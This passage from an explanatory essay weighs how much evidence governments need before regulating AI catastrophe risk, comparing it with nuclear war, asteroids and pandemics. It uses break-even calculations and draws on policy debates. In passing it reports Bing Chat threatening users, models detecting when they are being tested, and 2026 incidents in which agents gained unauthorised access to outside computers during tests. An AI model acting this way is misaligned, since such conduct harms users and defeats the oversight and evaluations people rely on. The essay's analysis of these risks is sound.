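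The exception is a model in which developing science always takes almost 200,000 years. Any species able to ask the question would then have a long history, so we could learn nothing about the risk from our own. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this model implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

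The dispute matters less for most of the evidence about nuclear war and AI. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would have left billions of others to record it, so 80 years without one are reasonably good evidence about wars of that size. Most AI accidents that could have happened so far would also have left many survivors, so the lack of any mass-casualty accident is real evidence, although it covers only a few years and weaker systems.

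### Where AI differs from the physics cases

Konopinski's team could assume the worst at each uncertain step and still conclude that the air would not burn. That approach does not settle the argument about AI, because Carlsmith's argument leads to catastrophe if one assumes the worst at every step and to no catastrophe if one assumes the best. Nuclear physics predicts how fast hot air loses energy, but there is no settled theory that predicts which aims an AI system will acquire in training.

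AI also has no equivalent of cosmic rays. These cause many collisions with more energy than those in a collider, so physicists have evidence from more extreme conditions than they can create. AI evaluators test today's systems, but developers then build more capable ones.

The other main difference is that AI risk, like the risk of nuclear war, depends on human choices. AI developers may read a warning and add safeguards, whereas no warning can change how nitrogen nuclei behave.

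*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The paper calls the difference "one of degree", because the engineers also had no large trials from which to calculate the chance of disaster. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a measured frequency before taking a warning seriously. But the engineers had seen seals damaged on earlier flights and knew what a failed seal could do to a rocket. The incidents of July 2026 are comparable to the damaged seals, but nobody understands as well how such incidents could lead to an AI takeover.

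Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett, who worked on the fault tree for accidental nuclear war, have also adapted fault trees to AI. Their organisation, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), has examined which methods can carry over from one danger to another. GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis* recommends quantifying a risk only when there is a rigorous enough basis, and rejects both quantifying everything and refusing to quantify anything uncertain. That standard would allow estimates of how often a tested AI system breaks rules, but probably not a single probability of extinction from AI.

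Baum concluded in 2018 that researchers poorly understand the human consequences even of asteroid impacts. Nobody can show that survivors of an impact would fail to recover, so a critic who rejects the case for AI risk because it lacks this evidence is applying a standard that the case for asteroid risk doesn't meet either. The missing evidence matters less for asteroids because large impacts are so rare.

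## How much evidence different decisions require

A government worried about an AI catastrophe could fund research, make companies disclose more, restrict a product or halt development altogether. Being wrong would do much more harm with some of these decisions than with others, so some require more evidence.

| Decision | Cost if the danger is not real | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
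| Fund research | Money and researchers' time | A specific account of the danger that research could support or undermine |
| Require disclosure | Paperwork and some loss of commercial secrecy | Reason to think that companies hold important information that outsiders lack |
| Restrict a product | Lost benefits to users and lost sales | Tests or incidents showing that this product could do serious harm |
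| Halt development | Lost benefits to everyone and much greater government power | Strong evidence that the danger is large, that a halt would reduce it and that cheaper measures would not |

The right-hand column is a matter of judgement, but few people would put the rows in a different order.

### A break-even calculation

One way to judge a measure without knowing the risk is to work out how large the risk would have to be for the measure to pay:

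p = C / (f × L)

C is the cost of the measure, f is the fraction of the risk it removes, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. The result, p, is the break-even probability.

Suppose a measure costs $8 billion and removes 1% of a risk to all 8 billion people, and each life is valued at $1 million. The loss would be $8 quadrillion:

p = $8 billion / (0.01 × $8 quadrillion) = 1 in 10,000

The measure is worth taking if the catastrophe has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening without it. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38%, which is 38 times that threshold, and the AI experts' is 3%, which is 300 times the threshold. The two groups could therefore agree on this measure despite disagreeing about the risk.

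The fraction of the risk removed matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. If the $8 billion removed only 0.01% of the risk, the break-even probability would be 1%. The measure would still be justified on the experts' estimate, but not on the superforecasters'. The value of a life is easier to settle, since US agencies put it at more than $10 million. Using their figure would lower the break-even probability by a factor of ten or more.

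The remaining chance of a 3 km asteroid hitting Earth this century is about 1 in 2 million. By the same method, removing that risk entirely would justify spending at most $4 billion, even if the impact would kill everyone.

### What the calculation leaves out

The cost of a measure includes the value of any benefits that people give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-year halt to AI development would cost the world $1 trillion a year and halve the risk of extinction. The break-even probability would be 0.25%, so the halt would be justified even on the superforecasters' estimate. Now add the modest assumption that medical advances from AI would have prevented 1% of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths. The 6 million lives lost over the decade would add $6 trillion to the cost and raise the break-even probability to 0.4%, just above the superforecasters' estimate, so the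 halt would no longer be justified.

Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, argues in Scientific American against a shutdown, which he says makes sense only if people don't care much about what AI could do for them. That is too strong, because someone who expected all the benefits in the example but put the risk at 10% would still favour a halt. But he is right that a shutdown would give up likely benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He supports AI safety research, which would also reduce smaller and more certain harms. He also supports measures that lower the risk of extinction from any cause, such as better pandemic surveillance and fewer nuclear weapons.

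A measure can also backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could increase the danger. Many services would depend on the same models, so attackers could exploit one flaw across all of them, as they did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would also have the access they need to study safety. Suppose a restriction has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 2% and a 40% chance of raising it by 3%. The expected reduction is zero, so the restriction is not worth imposing however large the risk is.

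Multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes creates another problem. If extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, the $8 billion measure is worth its cost at a risk of about 1 in 12.5 billion. With a threshold that low, almost any scenario would justify the spending, including Ng's radio waves that attract hostile aliens. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. Vast stakes can also count against caution, since a halt might have a tiny chance of permanently preventing a very good future.

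This objection is much weaker against an estimate of 3%, because people routinely insure against less likely events. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the 3% has no sound basis either, so multiplying it by billions of lives gives a false impression of rigour.

The calculation also leaves out legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that governments must be able to justify restrictions to the public, which puts the burden of evidence on the people who propose them. But companies that build more powerful AI may also impose a risk on people who have not agreed to bear it.

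### The debate over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against mass-casualty incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse.

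In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both statements and reply that requiring too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to collect. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a reason not to write down what they know, because an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's email about a danger in court.

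Casper and colleagues also warn against relying on a clean record. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. At 95% confidence, nine successes rule out only failure rates above 28% per flight.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce evidence and usually cost much less.

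They list 15 such rules, including registration of new models with the government, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had adopted one.

They also compare some calls for more evidence to the campaigns that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used to delay regulation. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a fair reason to question the motives behind such calls, but smoking had a record of deaths, and AI takeover has no similar record. Researchers had already linked cigarettes to many deaths by 1965, when a doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without better evidence.

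The two sides disagree less than they seem. Bommasani's group also wanted incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues found its proposals vague. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since proposed more specific ways for governments to produce evidence as well as follow it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies publish their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal action. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what to do if certain evidence appears, so that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on a plan.

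*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, likewise asks governments to set up reporting by leading developers. A California law signed in September 2025 already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Disclosure would mostly provide evidence about the early steps in a threat model, such as how often AI agents break rules or how much they help novices. It would reveal much less about whether people could recover from a takeover.

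### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may get stuck with measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend a particular policy.

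Waiting may not bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to detect when someone is testing them, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities.

Some developers have acted without conclusive evidence. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. The laboratory trial of 153 novices that summer suggested a modest benefit at most, so the safeguards may have been premature. But they inconvenienced users much less than withholding the models would have, and if the companies had waited and the trial had found a large benefit, they might have had little time to add them.

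Defenders of precaution think governments should worry more about mistakes that nobody can reverse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company can release a model now or spend a year testing it first, at a cost of $1 billion. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it would cause $30 billion of harm. The expected harm of $1.5 billion is more than the cost of testing, so the company should wait. If the company could withdraw the model after the first $5 billion of harm, the same 5% chance would mean an expected harm of only $250 million, and releasing the model immediately would be better.

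This matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that finds a danger after release can stop offering its own service but cannot recall downloaded copies.

The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a mild version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. A stronger version would prohibit an activity until its supporters had shown that it was safe. In 2014 Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued for a strong version when an activity could ruin everyone, reasoning that people who keep taking small risks of ruin will eventually be ruined. A thousand independent 0.1% risks together give a 63% chance of ruin.

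Taleb and colleagues applied the principle to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, because they thought only the crops could cause harm that spread worldwide. Many scientists disagreed about the crops. The case for applying the principle is therefore only as convincing as the argument that the harm could spread, which is one of the disputed steps in the case for AI takeover. Forgoing a technology can also cause irreversible losses, for example if AI would have helped to stop an engineered pandemic.

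### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect more evidence to settle the dispute between people who see AI as a normal technology and people who expect an uncontrollable superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend policies that would help whichever side is right. They call this approach resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. It includes early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks.

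They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Checks on synthetic DNA orders would help stop that person, as well as attackers who had never used AI. RAND adds that resilience could serve a country's own interests, since a country that starts late but manages AI failures well could benefit more than an early leader. RAND considers this plausible even if the advantage in resilience is modest.

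The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI's economic effects have so far looked normal but thinks its risks do not. AI systems develop abilities that even their developers did not expect, and he argues that this justifies government restrictions on what companies can sell. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that three features of a restriction should raise the standard of evidence:

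- It responds to harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It limits the freedom of people who would not be directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose products criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

They point out that nuclear nonproliferation has needed a treaty, inspections and decades of diplomacy, even though bomb-makers depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equally effective bottleneck. They estimated in 2026 that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time unless they became much stricter. They also note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Encryption later became essential to online banking and shopping.

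Resilience suits misuse because several steps remain after the AI has given its advice. It offers less protection against a takeover, because a capable AI could try to get round each defence and people might have no chance to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor support wider access to AI, including open models, but accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

They expect this danger to be small because an AI system would have to prove reliable on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The incidents of July 2026 weaken that argument, since AI agents gained access to outside computers without permission. But these were tests, and people did shut the agents down.

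Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have neglected resilience, which needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting a few companies can look attractive because a president could do it alone.

### How thresholds work in practice

Nuclear regulators use numerical safety goals. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a power plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. It also uses a working target of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had five major core meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the American target. Nobody could make this comparison for AI takeover, which is one reason older methods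 of regulation fit AI poorly. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) adds that AI has many uses and many private developers, and that its risks arise from how systems interact with institutions and infrastructure.

Asteroid policy needs less evidence because it mostly commits governments to searching for asteroids, which costs money but does not restrict what anyone can do. Congress did not have to prove that a collision was likely before it told NASA to search.

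National risk registers have another purpose, which is to help governments prepare. The UK's 2023 register describes a reasonable worst case for each danger and scores its likelihood and impact. It gives a pandemic a 5–25% chance within five years, but it treats AI as a chronic, long-term risk and does not score it in the same way. Since a register restricts nobody, officials can include a danger based on expert judgement.

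Some AI rules depend on how much computing power developers use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that computing power is a crude measure of danger. They think it is good enough for process rules, where a mistake usually leads to unnecessary paperwork, but a ban would need a more careful test.

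AI developers increasingly use capability thresholds, promising to strengthen security or limit access if a model reaches a certain level of ability, for instance in helping people make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such commitments were still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some of them into law.

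Some frameworks also refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Under a capability threshold, a model usually faces extra restrictions only if tests suggest that it has a dangerous ability. A safety case requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, so missing evidence counts against release.

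Neither method determines how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's decision on this before it releases a model. A nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator, but an AI company can often set its own limit and judge whether it has met that limit.

### Would one standard exclude the other dangers too?

People who say the evidence for AI catastrophe is too weak need a standard they would also apply to other dangers. The table tests four possible standards.

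| Standard of evidence | AI takeover | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear winter | Large asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm has already happened to people | No | No | No | No |
| Analysts can calculate a dependable probability | No | No | No | Yes |
| There are close precedents or tested models for spread and mass harm | No | Partly, from natural diseases | Partly, from wildfire smoke and climate models | Partly, from ancient impacts and climate models |
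| There is a specific pathway with evidence for its early links | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If we took seriously only dangers that have already harmed people, we would dismiss AI takeover, engineered pandemics, nuclear winter and large asteroid impacts. If we required a dependable probability instead, only asteroid impacts would qualify, as RAND's 2024 assessment found. A critic who dismisses AI takeover for either reason should also dismiss engineered pandemics and nuclear winter.

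The third standard is reasonable, and it does separate AI takeover from the other risks. It would not exclude a pandemic that someone started with AI's help, because the disease would spread and kill like any other.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research might show this. Nuclear war does not fit their definition, but the asteroid YR4 did. Nuclear winter and mirror bacteria also fit, since either might turn out to be physically or biologically impossible. The uncertainty about a speculative risk is a good reason to study it, but it does not show that governments should ignore the risk in the meantime.

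Mirror bacteria and AI are treated differently partly because acting against one would be less disruptive. A worldwide ban on creating mirror bacteria would disrupt little today because nobody depends on them yet, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI, and many researchers oppose a halt. A government could therefore ban mirror bacteria and decline to halt AI without believing that the evidence for one catastrophe is much stronger than the evidence for the other.

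Many measures do not depend on evidence for the worst outcome. Hundreds of millions of direct deaths are reason enough to avoid a large nuclear war, whether or not the soot would cause a nuclear winter. Natural diseases are reason enough to monitor outbreaks. The attack on Hugging Face is reason enough to isolate AI agents properly during tests and to require prompt reports when they escape.
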